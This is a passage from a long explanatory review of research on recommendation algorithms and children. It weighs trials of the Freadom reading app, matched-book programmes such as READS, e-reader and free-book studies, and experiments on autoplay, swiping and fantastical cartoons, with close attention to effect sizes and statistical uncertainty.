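After the trial, the company gave personal recommendations to every eligible child, so there was no longer a control group. Researchers could still estimate the effect by using the threshold of 60 interactions in a method called regression discontinuity. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) explains that researchers can use this method when people receive a treatment if a measured quantity, the running variable, is above a cutoff. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced it in 1960, and it became popular in education because schools often assign pupils to programmes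 by test score.

In Freadom the running variable is the number of interactions. A child with 61 gets personal recommendations and a child with 58 does not, but the two are probably very similar otherwise. Researchers fit a line or curve to the results on each side of the cutoff of 60, giving most weight to children close to it, and measure the jump at the cutoff. Suppose, using invented figures, that children just below the cutoff go on to finish 2.0 stories in a fortnight, children just above it finish 2.6, and reading otherwise rises gradually with past use. The estimated effect of personalisation would then be 0.6 stories a fortnight.

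The method assumes that nothing else changes at 60 interactions, which is plausible here because children had no reason to know about the threshold. A harder problem is that the running variable, a child's interaction count, keeps changing. A child with 58 interactions one day may well have 60 within the week, so over several months the comparison group keeps losing its most active members as they cross the threshold.

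Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* to follow the effects over five months of ordinary use. The estimated effects on children who began to receive personal recommendations during that period were 2.5 times as large as those in the trial. This is unusual, because programmes that work in a trial tend to work less well when they are extended to everyone. The researchers suggest that an algorithm's effect in a trial may be a lower limit on its eventual effect.

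One app is weak evidence for a general rule, and the two estimates describe different children. The trial averaged over everyone with 60 or more interactions, many of whom had far more, while the regression discontinuity estimates the effect for children near the threshold. These newer users may have had more good stories left to discover, which would make personal recommendations more valuable to them. But heavy users gained more than light ones in the trial, which suggests the opposite, so the reason for the larger estimate remains unclear. Even 2.5 times the trial's gain in reading time would be only about six minutes a fortnight.

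The benefits were also concentrated in each child's first weeks. The predicted quality of the matches fell sharply as children used up the stories that suited them best, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the supply of stories limited the effect more than how sophisticated the algorithm was. Fading novelty could have produced a similar decline, but their explanation makes sense for a catalogue of a few thousand stories with a top 15 that children work their way through. It implies that a small reading app may do more good by commissioning more stories than by improving its software. It also gives no reason to expect the same decline on YouTube, where people upload new videos faster than any child could watch them.

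### A reading contest on the same app

Companies can increase reading without changing the recommendations. In *Digital interventions and habit formation in educational technology*, Agrawal, Athey and colleagues (2023) tested a reading contest on Freadom in the first half of 2022. They randomised 138 schools, with 9,337 pupils in grades 1 to 6. Pupils in the contest schools could see their position on a leaderboard that counted finished stories, and the top 1,000 each won a set of six books. The other schools kept the app's usual leaderboard, which was less prominent and had no prizes.

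During the contest, the average pupil in the contest schools finished 3.08 stories, 45% more than the 2.12 in the other schools. The researchers were more interested in the 12 weeks after the prizes ended, when pupils from the contest schools finished an average of 0.70 stories, compared with 0.40 for the others. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as a 75% increase and as consistent with pupils forming reading habits. Reading could have dropped below the control group's level, because psychologists have found that a reward can weaken a child's own interest in an activity.

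A difference of 0.30 stories in 12 weeks is a slight habit, and the estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.57). After 12 weeks, only 20.3% of the contest pupils and 19.0% of the others were still using the app. The contest came with notifications in the app and WhatsApp messages to parents, which may have reminded families about Freadom. Pupils from the contest schools also kept visiting the leaderboard more than twice as often as the others after the prizes were gone, which suggests that some of them still wanted to climb it.

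The contest raised the number of finished stories by a larger percentage than personalisation had, but the comparison is rough because the pupils, the period and the usual amount of reading were different. Still, it shows why a rise in use after an app introduces recommendations is weak evidence of their effect if streaks, prizes or reminders were added at the same time.

### From more reading to better reading

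Neither Freadom trial tested the children's English. The company assumes that more use of its app helps children learn, and Agrawal and colleagues consider this likely because education specialists vet every story. They also acknowledge that the stories a child is most likely to finish may not teach the most.

A recommender rewarded for finished stories could raise its score by offering shorter ones, but there is no sign of this in the trial's figures. Finished stories averaged about 6.7 minutes in both groups across the app, and in the personalised tray they were, if anything, slightly longer in the treatment group. The score can't show whether the stories were easier, because a finished story counts the same whether a seven-year-old already knows the words or struggles through ten new ones. The app offers three to five questions after each story, and the answers might have given some indication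 of comprehension. But the quiz is optional, so any comparison would have to account for the possibility that different children might choose to take it in each group.

The assumption that more use benefits children is safer on Freadom than on an open video platform. If every story is suitable and teaches some English, a child who finishes more of them probably benefits, provided the reading replaces something less useful. There is no similar reason to assume that a child benefits from an extra hour of unvetted videos.

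A trial in another app shows how engagement and learning can diverge. *An Outcome-Based Educational Recommender System* (Askarbekuly, Fayzrakhmanov and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 5,700 users of NamazApp, which teaches beginners how to perform Muslim prayer. It was not a study of children. For two weeks, one group followed a fixed sequence of lessons designed by the app's team, another received recommendations from collaborative filtering, and a third received recommendations based on the skills each lesson teaches. The mastery score was the sum of each learner's best quiz results for every skill.

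| Method | Sessions per learner | Recommendations clicked | Mastery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | 6.16 | 30.3% | 0.39 |
| Fixed sequence | 5.63 | 30.3% | 0.46 |
| Recommendations by skill | 5.02 | 30.1% | 0.42 |

Learners came back most often under collaborative filtering but mastered the least, so a company that looked only at sessions would have picked the method with the worst learning result. Clicks differed little between the methods. Askarbekuly and colleagues caution that they would need a larger and longer experiment to establish significant differences. Their mastery score also depends on which quizzes people took. A learner who already knows the steps of ritual washing but never takes the quiz on them gets no credit, which favours a fixed sequence that leads everyone through the quizzes in order. The researchers did not test the learners separately before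 and after the experiment.

Tests of book recommenders with children have often not measured learning. For *Personalized Book Recommendation to Young Readers* (2020), researchers built two recommenders into a reading platform for primary-school pupils, asked users to think aloud as they tried them, and followed up with questionnaires and interviews. They found that the recommenders were feasible and could be improved, but did not measure reading.

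The closest trial that tested children's learning was in mathematics, and it personalised exercises by level rather than taste. In *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, de Barros and Ganimian (2023) studied 1,528 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 15 selective state schools in Rajasthan, India. All used Mindspark, a program that adapts its exercises to the pupil. The researchers switched this feature off for half the pupils, who got only exercises for their own grade. The others got exercises matched to their results on a diagnostic test, which for most were from several grades below.

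After nine months, pupils given exercises at their own level scored 0.05 standard deviations higher on a separate maths test, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The data ruled out an average benefit above 0.13. An earlier trial of the whole Mindspark program had found much larger gains in half the time, so de Barros and Ganimian doubt that those gains came from matching exercises to each pupil. But these schools admit pupils by entrance exam, which leaves less variation for the software to adapt to. Almost three in ten pupils also missed the final test, at similar rates in both groups.

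The pupils who started in the bottom quarter of their grade did benefit, by 0.22 standard deviations, although the evidence for this is weaker once the researchers adjust for the number of comparisons they made. Grade-level work is hardest for these pupils. The Freadom trial, by contrast, left out children who had read very little on the app.

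## Trials of matching books to children

Freadom's recommender got children to finish more stories, but nobody tested whether their reading improved. Researchers in the United States have tested this with a simpler kind of recommender, in a programme called READS for Summer Learning. The programme posts free books to primary-school children during the summer holiday, when children from poorer families tend to fall behind. James Kim, an education researcher now at Harvard, developed it through a series of randomised trials that began in 2004. A computer chose nearly all the books in most of the trials.

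### How the computer chooses

The software in *Effects of a Voluntary Summer Reading Intervention on Reading Achievement* (Kim, 2006) uses each child's reading level and interests. Each child takes a standardised reading test in June, and the score is converted into Lexiles, a commercial scale that grades both readers and books. Books with rarer words and longer sentences have higher Lexile levels. Each child also rates 25 categories of children's books by picking one of four faces, from "I don't like it" to "I really like it!"

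The software uses these answers to choose eight titles from a list of 240. It looks for titles within 50 Lexiles of the child's score, starting with the categories that the child rated most highly. A girl who scores 600 and rates animal stories highest would get animal stories between 550 and 650 Lexiles, with titles from her next-favourite categories if there were fewer than eight.

This rule doesn't use data from other children, and the list stays the same even if the girl hates the first book. But because the rule needs no reading history, it can recommend books to a child who hardly reads, which Freadom's model could not do.

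The case for matching by level rested partly on a 1995 study by Carver and Liebert, in which 43 children read library books for two hours a day over six weeks and their reading did not improve. Carver and Liebert thought this was because most of the children had picked books several grades below their level, but they did not test this explanation by varying the difficulty of the books.

### Books with and without lessons

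The 2004 pilot involved 331 children in grades 1 to 5 at one school, according to *READS* (Gill, 2018), a summary for the Wallace Foundation, which supported the research. One group received ten matched books over the summer, and the comparison group received ten after a reading test in the autumn. White and Kim (2010), in *Can Silent Reading in the Summer Reduce Socioeconomic Differences in Reading Achievement?*, report that the children with summer books said they had read about three more books than the others, but their test scores were no higher.

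Kim therefore added lessons in June 2005, when teachers showed fourth graders in ten schools how to reread, predict, summarise, ask questions and make connections as they read. The children also practised reading a 100-word passage aloud twice, as they would later do with a parent. About half of the 552 children then received eight matched books, with postcards to fill in and letters asking parents to listen to them read. The comparison group had the same lessons but received no books until after the autumn test, so this trial measured the combined effect of the books, postcards and letters.

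Children who received the books scored 0.08 standard deviations higher (p = 0.059). If the programme had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about six times in a hundred. The difference was statistically significant only in some subgroups, although Gill writes that READS children did "significantly better". The estimate was 0.22 for Black children, which was significant, 0.14 for Latino children, which fell just short of significance, and −0.17 for Asian children, which was not significant.

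The children who got the books reported reading aloud with their families more than the comparison group did, but they did not report reading more on their own or having more books at home. If the gain was real, it may have come from reading to a parent as much as from the choice of books.

A second trial that year tried to separate the effects of the programme's parts. It began with 514 children in grades 3 to 5 at two schools, and White and Kim give results for 400. One group got only matched books, a second also practised reading aloud, and a third got both of these and the comprehension lessons. A comparison group got no books or lessons before the autumn test.

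In the autumn, the comparison group averaged 203.1 and the children who got only books averaged 203.6. The group that added reading aloud averaged 204.8, which was not significantly higher than the comparison group. The group that got the full programme of lessons averaged 207.0, which was significantly higher. Reading more books does not explain this difference, since 23% of the full-programme group reported reading at least four of their eight books, compared with 34% of the books-only group.

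This is the most direct evidence that sending a child well-matched books is not enough, but it is not very precise. The p-value for the full programme (below 0.03) implies a margin of error of about 3.5 points on each comparison, and White and Kim count 1.56 points as a month of learning. The trial could therefore have missed a two-month gain from matched books alone.

### A wish list in California

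In 2007, Guryan and Kim tried the programme with 370 fourth graders in a poor Californian district. Most came from Spanish-speaking homes, and nearly three-quarters were still learning English. The children drew up wish lists at a school book fair, according to *The Impact of a Voluntary Summer Reading Program on Low-Income Latinx Children*, a summary by the anti-poverty research centre J-PAL. The researchers then narrowed each list to the ten titles closest to the child's reading level. All the children had reading lessons before the summer holiday, but the comparison group got no books.

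About 67% of the children given books said they read six or more over the summer, against 46% of the comparison group. The comprehension and vocabulary scores of the children given books did not improve relative to the comparison group, and the average in all groups fell from the 24th percentile to the 18th. Inviting some of the families to three literacy evenings made no difference, though more than half of those invited never came.

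Even with the wish lists, the ten books were on average too difficult for two-thirds of the children. No group in California received books chosen by the computer, so the trial cannot show that such books would have worked better, although White and Kim take the result as support for matching. Children still learning English might have gained nothing from the computer's choices either.

### The North Carolina trials

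The next trial, in 2011, covered 1,421 third graders in 19 schools in North Carolina. One group got lessons and ten books, eight of them matched. A second group got the same, plus phone calls from a teacher over the summer. The comparison group had ordinary reading lessons and no matched books. What Works Clearinghouse, the US education department's evaluation service, reviewed the trial in *Replicating the Effects of a Teacher-Scaffolded Voluntary Summer Reading Program* (2022). It accepted the design without reservations but reported no statistically significant effect.

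In the high-poverty schools, where at least 75% of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, READS had a positive effect of 0.08 standard deviations without the calls and 0.11 with them. In the less poor schools, the comparison children unexpectedly made more progress than the READS children.

Kim's team then ran a trial large enough to check this. In 2013 they randomly assigned 6,383 second and third graders in 59 schools either to READS or to maths lessons with no summer books. The software now chose from 519 titles. As before, each READS child received eight matched books and two that the teacher had used in the lessons. Every book came with a leaflet of questions to answer and post back.

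Autumn tests showed no significant difference overall. Guryan, Kim and Quinn (2014) found an effect only for third-grade girls, of 0.07, in *Does Reading During the Summer Build Reading Skills?* But in *Delayed Effects of a Low-Cost and Large-Scale Summer Reading Intervention*, Kim, Guryan and colleagues (2016) report a statistically significant difference on the state reading test the following spring, nine months after the programme ended, when READS children scored 0.04 standard deviations higher.

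It is odd for an effect to appear late. Kim and colleagues suggest that the state test, which is untimed and takes about three hours, measures something closer to what the lessons taught. The two results may also differ less than they seem, because neither test could reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.05.

| READS trial | What comparison children got | Effect on reading scores | Distinguishable from zero? |
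|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 pilot | No books until after the test | None found | No |
| 2005, ten schools | Lessons, but no books until after the test | 0.08 SD | Borderline |
| 2005, matched books only | No lessons, and no books until after the test | 0.5 points (about 0.02 SD) | No |
| 2005, books and all lessons | No lessons, and no books until after the test | 3.9 points (about 0.16 SD) | Yes |
| 2007, California | Lessons, no books | None found | No |
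| 2011, North Carolina | Ordinary lessons, no matched books | No clear overall effect | No |
| 2013, North Carolina | Maths lessons, no books | 0.04 SD after nine months | Yes |

The two figures marked "about" are based on the assumption that scores were as widely spread as in the ten-school trial. Effects of this size are typical for summer reading programmes. A 2013 review by Kim and Quinn of 41 such programmes, cited in *A Quasi-Experimental Study of the Achievement Impacts*, found an average effect of 0.10.

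### Where "nearly 1.5 months" comes from

Gill reports the 2013 result as a gain of nearly 1.5 months of reading skills in high-poverty schools. On North Carolina's test, children gain an average of 5.38 points between grade 3 and grade 4, or 0.45 points a month over 12 months. READS raised scores by 0.42 points across all schools, which is a little under one month's gain. The gain of nearly 1.5 months in high-poverty schools is therefore about 0.65 points.

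For the 2005 trials, White and Kim divided a year's progress by nine months instead of 12, because children's reading improves little over the summer. By that method, 0.65 points is about 1.1 months of progress. With either divisor, the effect in high-poverty schools is 0.05 standard deviations. It sounds larger in months because children of this age improve by only about half a standard deviation in a year.

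In these schools, the programme raised the share of children reading at grade level by 2.4 percentage points. That could be worthwhile for a programme that costs $250 to $480 a child and compares well with tutoring. The evidence for emphasising high-poverty schools is weaker, because their result was not reliably different from the 0.01 found in the other schools.

### Matched books against other books

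None of these trials had a comparison group that received free books chosen another way, such as at random from the same list. A positive result could therefore come from owning more books, the match, the lessons or a parent's attention. The null result for the books-only group in 2005 is more informative about matching. If free books and a good match had little effect together, the match probably had little effect by itself.

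A 2014 trial described by Gill came closer to comparing two ways of choosing books. It randomly assigned 27 high-poverty schools that had already used READS either to repeat the programme unchanged or to let teachers adapt it. Children in both groups got free books. At 11 of the 13 schools that adapted the programme, teachers changed the computer's selections, often giving harder books to children they thought could manage them. Pupils at these 13 schools were more likely to call their books "just right" and less likely to call them too easy, and they scored significantly higher on the autumn test.

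Those teachers evidently knew something about their pupils that didn't show up in a test score or a survey. But they also changed the timing of lessons, held extra events and found new ways to attract parents, so the better scores may have had little to do with the books.

Children have also gained from books they chose without matching. Allington and McGill-Franzen let children in 17 high-poverty schools choose 12 paperbacks to keep each summer for three years. Children who received the books scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on Florida's state test than those who received none, and the poorest scored 0.21 higher. White and Kim call this "somewhat surprising", since nobody had checked the books' difficulty. The programme cost roughly $65 a child each summer, according to its researchers' article in the education magazine Kappan.

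The Florida gain is larger than the 0.04 from North Carolina, but it followed three summers of books instead of one, and the children took a different test. Still, the Florida result shows that children can benefit from free books that no computer has matched to their level.

A direct comparison would give every child the same number of free books, with the software choosing for half the children and the other half choosing for themselves. It would have to be very large. The 59-school trial analysed 5,569 children to detect an effect of about 0.05. If better selection added half that effect, a trial of the same design would need around 22,000 children to detect it.

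### A thousand books on an e-reader

One approach is to give children access to a whole library and let them choose their own books. *A Library in the Palm of Your Hand?* (Anger, Christoph and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,000 children aged 11 and 12 from low-income homes across Germany. Half were assigned an e-reader with a year's subscription to about 1,000 books suitable for their age. The device had no games, apps or web browser. For the first four months, these children also received postcards recommending particular books, but the postcards were not personalised. The other half got no device.

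A child using such a device can open another book within seconds if the first seems too hard or too dull. Anger and colleagues consider this important because it makes a good match more likely without anyone testing the child's level.

| | After 12 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Read an e-book in the past four weeks | +18 points | +14 points |
| Read a printed book in the past four weeks | +6 points | No lasting difference |
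| Read on at least two days a week | +8.5 points | +9 points |
| Reading comprehension | +0.13 SD | About +0.13 SD |
| Good or very good maths grade | +9 points | +10 points |

Points in the table are percentage points. The children kept the devices, but the subscription ended after a year. A difference in reading habits still remained 18 months later, partly because the share of comparison children who read at least twice a week had fallen from 74% to 61%.

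The evidence on comprehension is weaker than that on habits, since the p-value was 0.08 both times. Grades in German did not improve, which is surprising for a reading programme, but maths grades did. To investigate why, the researchers gave the children four maths problems at the end of the study. Those with e-readers did better only on the two that involved a lot of reading. The children with e-readers also reported fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties, by 0.15 standard deviations after a year and 0.22 after 30 months.

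The children reported their own reading and grades, and those given a free device may have exaggerated to please the people who sent it. Exaggeration would not explain higher scores on a reading test. However, by the last survey, a larger share of the comparison group than of the e-reader group had dropped out. Those who left had not been noticeably weaker readers at the start, but they could have differed in other ways.

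The German children may have benefited from the wide choice, from having any books at all, or from a screen with nothing else on it. As with READS, only a comparison group with a different set of books could separate these explanations.

### Seven books a year in Milwaukee

The largest recent trial of free books used hardly any personal matching. Geoffrey Borman randomly assigned 60 high-poverty schools in Milwaukee either to receive books every year from 2018 to 2023 or to wait until the study was over. The results appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. In an ASU News interview about them, *Book reading over summer months proven to boost educational gains in kids*, Borman says that the books fitted pupils' grade and reading level but not their individual tastes. The charity that supplied the books suggests that children trade with classmates, for example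 by swapping a book about football for one about baseball.

*Findings From A Randomized Controlled Trial, And The Impact We're Making*, Bernie's Book Bank's own account, reports a gain of 25 to 32% of a school year for children who were in grades 1 and 2 at the start and stayed in the district. For children who stayed at the same school for all five years, it reports 52 to 65%. The ASU News figure of about two-thirds of a school year applies only to this second group.

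As expected, children who received more books gained more. But families who stay in one place for five years differ from those who move, so the smaller estimate is more reliable in one respect: it relies less on assumptions about who stayed. That estimate was statistically significant, and the children received an average of 34 books each, at a cost of $16 a year. Expressing the gain as a fraction of a school year can make a modest difference in test scores sound large, as it does with READS. Even so, the children made this gain without a survey of their interests or software to choose their books.

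The study also ran through the pandemic, when many children could not get to a school library, so free books may have made more difference than they would in an ordinary year.

### Accelerated Reader and the argument over levels

READS uses a child's level to decide which books to post, but some schools use levels to limit what pupils may borrow. Accelerated Reader, a commercial program, tests pupils' reading, gives each a range of book levels to choose from, and sets a short computer quiz on every book they finish. Two English trials tested it for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that evaluates teaching programmes. In 2015, Gorard, Siddiqui and See reported a gain of 0.24 standard deviations among 349 pupils who had started secondary school behind in English. The other trial, in about 180 primary schools and published in 2021, found no extra progress on average.

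The primary-school trial is much larger, and it is better evidence of what to expect when many schools adopt the program. Neither trial isolates the effect of the levels, because Accelerated Reader also includes quizzes, points and regular reading time.

One objection to restricting children by reading level is that the scales measure so little about a book. A Lexile level is based on words and sentences, so a novel about a violent marriage, written in short, plain sentences, could be rated easier than a field guide to beetles. A child who already knows a lot about beetles might read the guide without trouble.

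A child's own level is uncertain too. In the 2013 North Carolina trial, children's scores had a standard deviation of 172 Lexiles, and the test's reliability was about 0.93. The usual formula gives a typical error of

172 × √(1 − 0.93) ≈ 46 Lexiles

This is nearly as wide as the 50-Lexile margin in the matching rule. For roughly one child in four, the true level would differ from the measured level by more than 50 Lexiles. The test is therefore not precise enough to justify a school refusing a child a book because it is 60 Lexiles too high.

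The American Association of School Librarians also objects to shelving or labelling library books by level, because labels discourage browsing and let classmates see who is a weak reader. Choosing freely may itself make children want to read. The Florida and German trials found gains while letting children choose any of the books on offer, whatever their difficulty.

Those who favour levels can reply that children and parents often misjudge difficulty. White and Kim describe a working-class mother who spent $45 on Harry Potter books that her daughter could not understand. A warning about the difficulty would have saved her the money. Cases like this are a reason to advise families about levels, which schools can do without forbidding the books. At two of the North Carolina schools that adapted READS, teachers talked to the children about the books the computer had picked for them.

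## Experiments on swiping, autoplay and recommended video

Autoplay, or the ability to swipe past a dull video, could affect children regardless of what the videos contain. Viewing histories like those of the American toddlers can't separate these effects from those of the recommender or the content. Experimenters can change the interface, the selection or the content and measure what the child does next. Few such experiments have involved children, and most of those showed each child less than an hour of video.

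### Autoplay in 24 homes

Hiniker, Heung and colleagues (2018), in *Coco's Videos*, tested autoplay on children aged 3 to 5. They built a video app and sent it on tablets to 24 American families. Before watching, the child set a time limit, picked something to do afterwards, such as reading a book, and made a playlist that fitted the limit. When the playlist ended, a cartoon character called Coco named the chosen activity and asked whether the child was ready for it.

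The researchers varied what else happened at that point. In the neutral version, a button let the child start a new playlist. The autoplay version added a small player in the corner of the screen, which began showing videos that YouTube recommended based on the last one. A third version locked the child out for three minutes. Each family used each version for a week, in varying order, and the app switched versions without notice.

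After the playlist ended, tablet sessions continued for longer with the autoplay version than with either of the other two. Hiniker and colleagues report the differences in logarithms, without giving the base or converting them to minutes. This extra time was about 21% longer with autoplay than with the neutral version if they used natural logarithms, or about 55% longer if they used base 10. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero. The extra time also includes any period when autoplayed videos were running, so some of it may have passed with nobody watching.

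The tablet recorded sound around the end of each playlist, producing 292 usable clips. Children answered Coco in 40% of the clips without autoplay but in 16% of those with it. With autoplay, they were also less likely to move on by themselves, and parents stepped in more often to stop the viewing. One parent said the extra videos "made it hard to tell her that the videos were done". In a survey afterwards, 71% of parents preferred the app without autoplay, and the rest had no preference.

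Locking children out did not significantly shorten the extra time compared with the neutral version, although the trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit. It did not reduce parents' interventions either. One parent reported that their child left the app and opened YouTube. Hiniker and colleagues conclude that avoiding autoplay helps families more than enforcing a limit does. Their results support this, but even the neutral version had warnings, a time limit and a planned activity, so YouTube with autoplay switched off would give a child much less help in stopping. Most of the families were also white and fairly well off.

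The autoplay version changed both the interface and the selection of videos, because the next video started by itself and YouTube's recommender had picked it. A version that automatically replayed the child's own playlist would have helped to separate their effects. Commercial platforms combine many more such features, and *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reinforce one another.

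Children took 53% of their videos from a list of ones they had recently watched, which the app opened by default. Of their other choices, 69% came from 12 channels the researchers had picked by hand, and the rest came from searches. This suggests that preschoolers often choose from what is already on the screen, whether a person or an algorithm put it there. But searching took more effort, and the researchers did not vary which list appeared first.

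### Swiping and recommendations, tested separately

Siy, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Swipes and Recommendations*, tested swiping and recommendations separately in a laboratory experiment with 180 children. Using ten minutes of YouTube Shorts, the researchers independently varied whether a child could swipe to the next video and whether the videos came from recommendations, which made four combinations. Other children watched longer videos for comparison.

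The researchers tested memory with the digit-span task, in which a child hears a list of digits and repeats it. The lists get longer until the child fails, and the child's span is the length of the longest list repeated correctly. This forward version measures short-term memory, since the child only has to hold the digits in mind. In the backward version, the child repeats the digits in reverse order, so the correct answer to "three, eight, five" is "five, eight, three". This version measures working memory, which is part of executive function, because the child has to reorder the digits while remembering them.

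Children switched between videos more often when they could swipe and when the videos were recommended. But neither digit-span score differed significantly among the four combinations, or between Shorts and the longer videos. The experiment therefore doesn't directly support the idea that rapid switching leaves a child less able to hold things in mind.

The experiment did find one sign of a connection, a marginal association between working memory and frequent switching, but this could be due to chance. Even a firm association would be hard to interpret, because the researchers controlled which children could swipe but not how often they did it. A child with a weak working memory might lose the thread of a video sooner and move on. Surveys have the same problem. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in June 2026 that poorer working memory was a recurring theme in 42 studies of short video,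 but the researchers who reviewed them thought there wasn't enough evidence to blame the videos.

It is also unclear why recommended videos led to more switching. The children may have liked them less, or expected something better to come next. Siy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how YouTube chose the videos. Unless YouTube already had a child's viewing history, it had only a few minutes of behaviour to base its recommendations on, so the experiment would have tested general suggestions more than personal ones. A child's own feed, after months of use, could hold attention better and lead to less switching.

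### What ten minutes can rule out

With 180 children, the most precise comparison is 90 against 90. Without adjustment for earlier scores, it would have a margin of error of about 0.29 standard deviations and an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.42. The actual comparisons were less precise because some of the children watched longer videos. If there were six equal groups of 30, a comparison of any two would reliably detect only differences of about 0.72 or more. Adjusting for a memory test given before the viewing could narrow these margins considerably.

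The null result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large immediate effect. If children's spans have a standard deviation of one digit, an experiment of this size would probably have detected an effect if swiping had reduced the average span by a whole digit, but it could easily have missed a loss of a tenth of a digit. A single session can't show whether such a loss would accumulate over a year of daily use or disappear within hours.

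Digit span may also be the wrong measure. *Short-Form Videos Degrade Our Capacity to Retain Intentions* (Chiossi, Haliburton and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 60 adults on prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something planned. Participants had to keep an intention in mind through an interruption, during which they used TikTok, Twitter or YouTube, or did nothing in particular. Only TikTok made them significantly worse at remembering. The comparisons are small, with 60 people spread over four conditions, and TikTok differs from YouTube in content as well as in how quickly the videos change.

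In another experiment with adults, described in PsyPost's *The illusion of learning from short videos*, researchers in China showed students the same ten minutes of a travel documentary, either whole or cut into short clips. Those who watched the clips scored lower on a quiz about it. Neither result contradicts the findings of Siy and colleagues, because remembering a plan or the facts in a film is different from repeating digits. The preschoolers in Hiniker's trial had also made a plan before watching, and autoplay made them less likely to follow it. Nobody tested whether they had forgotten the plan or wanted another video.

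### Fast cartoons and impossible events

A recommender could also affect children by choosing videos that leave them mentally tired. Psychologists have studied two features that might do this, pace (how often the picture cuts or the scene changes) and fantasy (events that could not happen, such as a character running through a tunnel painted on a wall).

In the experiment that started much of this work, Lillard and Peterson (2011) had 60 four-year-olds watch nine minutes of *SpongeBob SquarePants*, watch a slower programme called *Caillou*, or draw. Children who had watched *SpongeBob* did worse afterwards on tests of executive function, including backward digit span. There were only 20 children in each group, and the researchers did not measure how long the effect lasted (KANW, *SpongeBob May Be Too Speedy for Preschool Brains*, 2011). With groups of 20, an experiment can reliably detect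 only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate its size, so the true effect is probably smaller than the observed one.

*SpongeBob* is both faster and more fantastical than *Caillou*, so Lillard, Drell and colleagues (2015) ran three more experiments, reported in *Further Examination of the Immediate Impact of Television on Children's Executive Function*. In one, four-year-olds who watched *Martha Speaks*, a fast and fantastical educational cartoon, scored as low on executive function as those who watched *SpongeBob*, and lower than those who read a book of the same *Martha Speaks* story. In another, which used four programmes to separate pace from fantasy, only fantasy affected scores.

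*The Short-Term Impact of Animation on the Executive Function of Children* (Fan and colleagues, 2021) repeated that design with more children and a wider range of ages. Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues made their own videos of a narrator reading a story and edited them to be fast or slow. Arian Namazi and Sadeghi (2024) compare the results in *The immediate impacts of TV programs on preschoolers' executive functions and attention*, a review of 15 papers.

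| Experiment | Children | Fast pace | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lillard and colleagues | 80, aged 4 | No effect found | Lower executive function |
| Fan and colleagues | 218, aged 4 to 7 | No effect found | Lower impulse control, working memory and flexibility |
| Kostyrka-Allchorne and colleagues | 187, aged 3½ to 5 | No effect found | Better impulse control |

The videos lasted only five or six minutes, which may explain the odd result in the last row. Listening to a narrator read about a witch on a broomstick may also be less demanding for a child than watching a cartoon that shows one impossible event after another.

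Most other experiments had similar results to the first two. PsyPost's *Fantastical content, not editing speed, depletes children's cognitive resources* reports a meta-analysis of 16 studies, in which 1,297 children aged 1½ to 6 tended to perform worse after fantastical programmes. A companion analysis found no significant effect of pace. Results for working memory are less consistent. One experiment that tested children before and after viewing found that fantastical content worsened their backward digit span, but another, with 143 five-year-olds, found no effect on working memory.

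Pace may still influence how children play. When 70 children aged 2 to 4½ watched a fast or slow edit of the same story, those who saw the fast one changed toys more often afterwards. An older experiment with 72 four-year-olds found no such difference between those who watched fast and slow versions of *Sesame Street*, although Arian Namazi and Sadeghi note that even the fast version was slower than today's programmes.

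In *Viewing Fantastical Events in Animated Television Shows* (2020), Li, Hsueh and colleagues randomly assigned 90 Chinese preschoolers to watch *Tom and Jerry*, watch *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse* or do their usual classroom activities. The *Tom and Jerry* group did worst on tests of executive function, but the two programmes differed in ways other than fantastical events that could also explain the result. *Tom and Jerry* has far more comic violence, and its episode consisted of three separate stories instead of one.

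Essex, Bedford and colleagues (2025), in *Toddlers Viewing Fantastical Cartoons*, tried to isolate the effect of fantasy by pairing clips from the same *Looney Tunes* episodes, with the same characters and similar editing. One clip in each pair contained an impossible event. Thirty-six 18-month-olds watched about seven minutes of fantastical clips on one visit and seven minutes of ordinary ones on another. Between viewings they did an eye-tracking task in which a black dot flashed on one side of the screen and, a second later, a target appeared on the other. Looking at the target brought up an animated animal, so toddlers could learn to ignore the dot and look at the other side before the target appeared.

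By the last round, the share of trials on which toddlers did this had risen by 45 percentage points after the ordinary clips and by 28 after the fantastical ones. That difference was significant (p = 0.04), but the difference over all the rounds was not (p = 0.09), and at most 26 toddlers in each condition provided usable data for the last round. The clips were also imperfectly matched, since the fantastical ones had 19 cuts compared with 14 in the ordinary ones, and about 23% more flicker. These differences were not significant, but with only eight pairs of clips, that is weak evidence that the clips were well matched.

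Whether children watch content or interact with it may also matter. In one experiment in the 2024 review, 72 children aged 4 and 6 either watched a clip about a panda in space or played a game with the same fantastical events. Impulse control fell after watching but not after playing. The interface can evidently change how the same content affects a child, although tapping through a game is very different from swiping through a feed.

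In all these cartoon experiments, researchers chose the videos. The findings could explain harm from a recommender only if it gave children more fantasy than they would otherwise watch, and broadcast television has always had plenty. Woods and colleagues coded toddlers' YouTube videos for flashing graphics and odd noises, which are closer to pace than to fantasy, so we can't tell from their data whether YouTube supplies more fantasy. The researchers in the cartoon experiments also tested children straight after viewing. A brief lapse in self-control could matter if a reading lesson came next, but much less before a bath.

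## Long-term studies of screen use, reading and development

The experiments with cartoons and Shorts tested children within minutes of viewing. Researchers study how years of daily use affect reading by following children in ordinary life and comparing those who use screens more with those who use them less. Nearly all of these studies measure how long children spend on screens or on particular kinds of app, and hardly any record whether a recommender chose the content. Such a study could establish that screen use harms reading without showing how much of the harm comes from recommendations.

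### A gap in scores without an effect

Even that much is difficult to establish, because families decide how much their children watch, and they also differ in other ways that can affect reading. Suppose a researcher gives 200 eight-year-olds a reading test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Half of the children have parents who read to them at bedtime. Suppose also that viewing has no effect on reading but is more common in the homes without bedtime stories.

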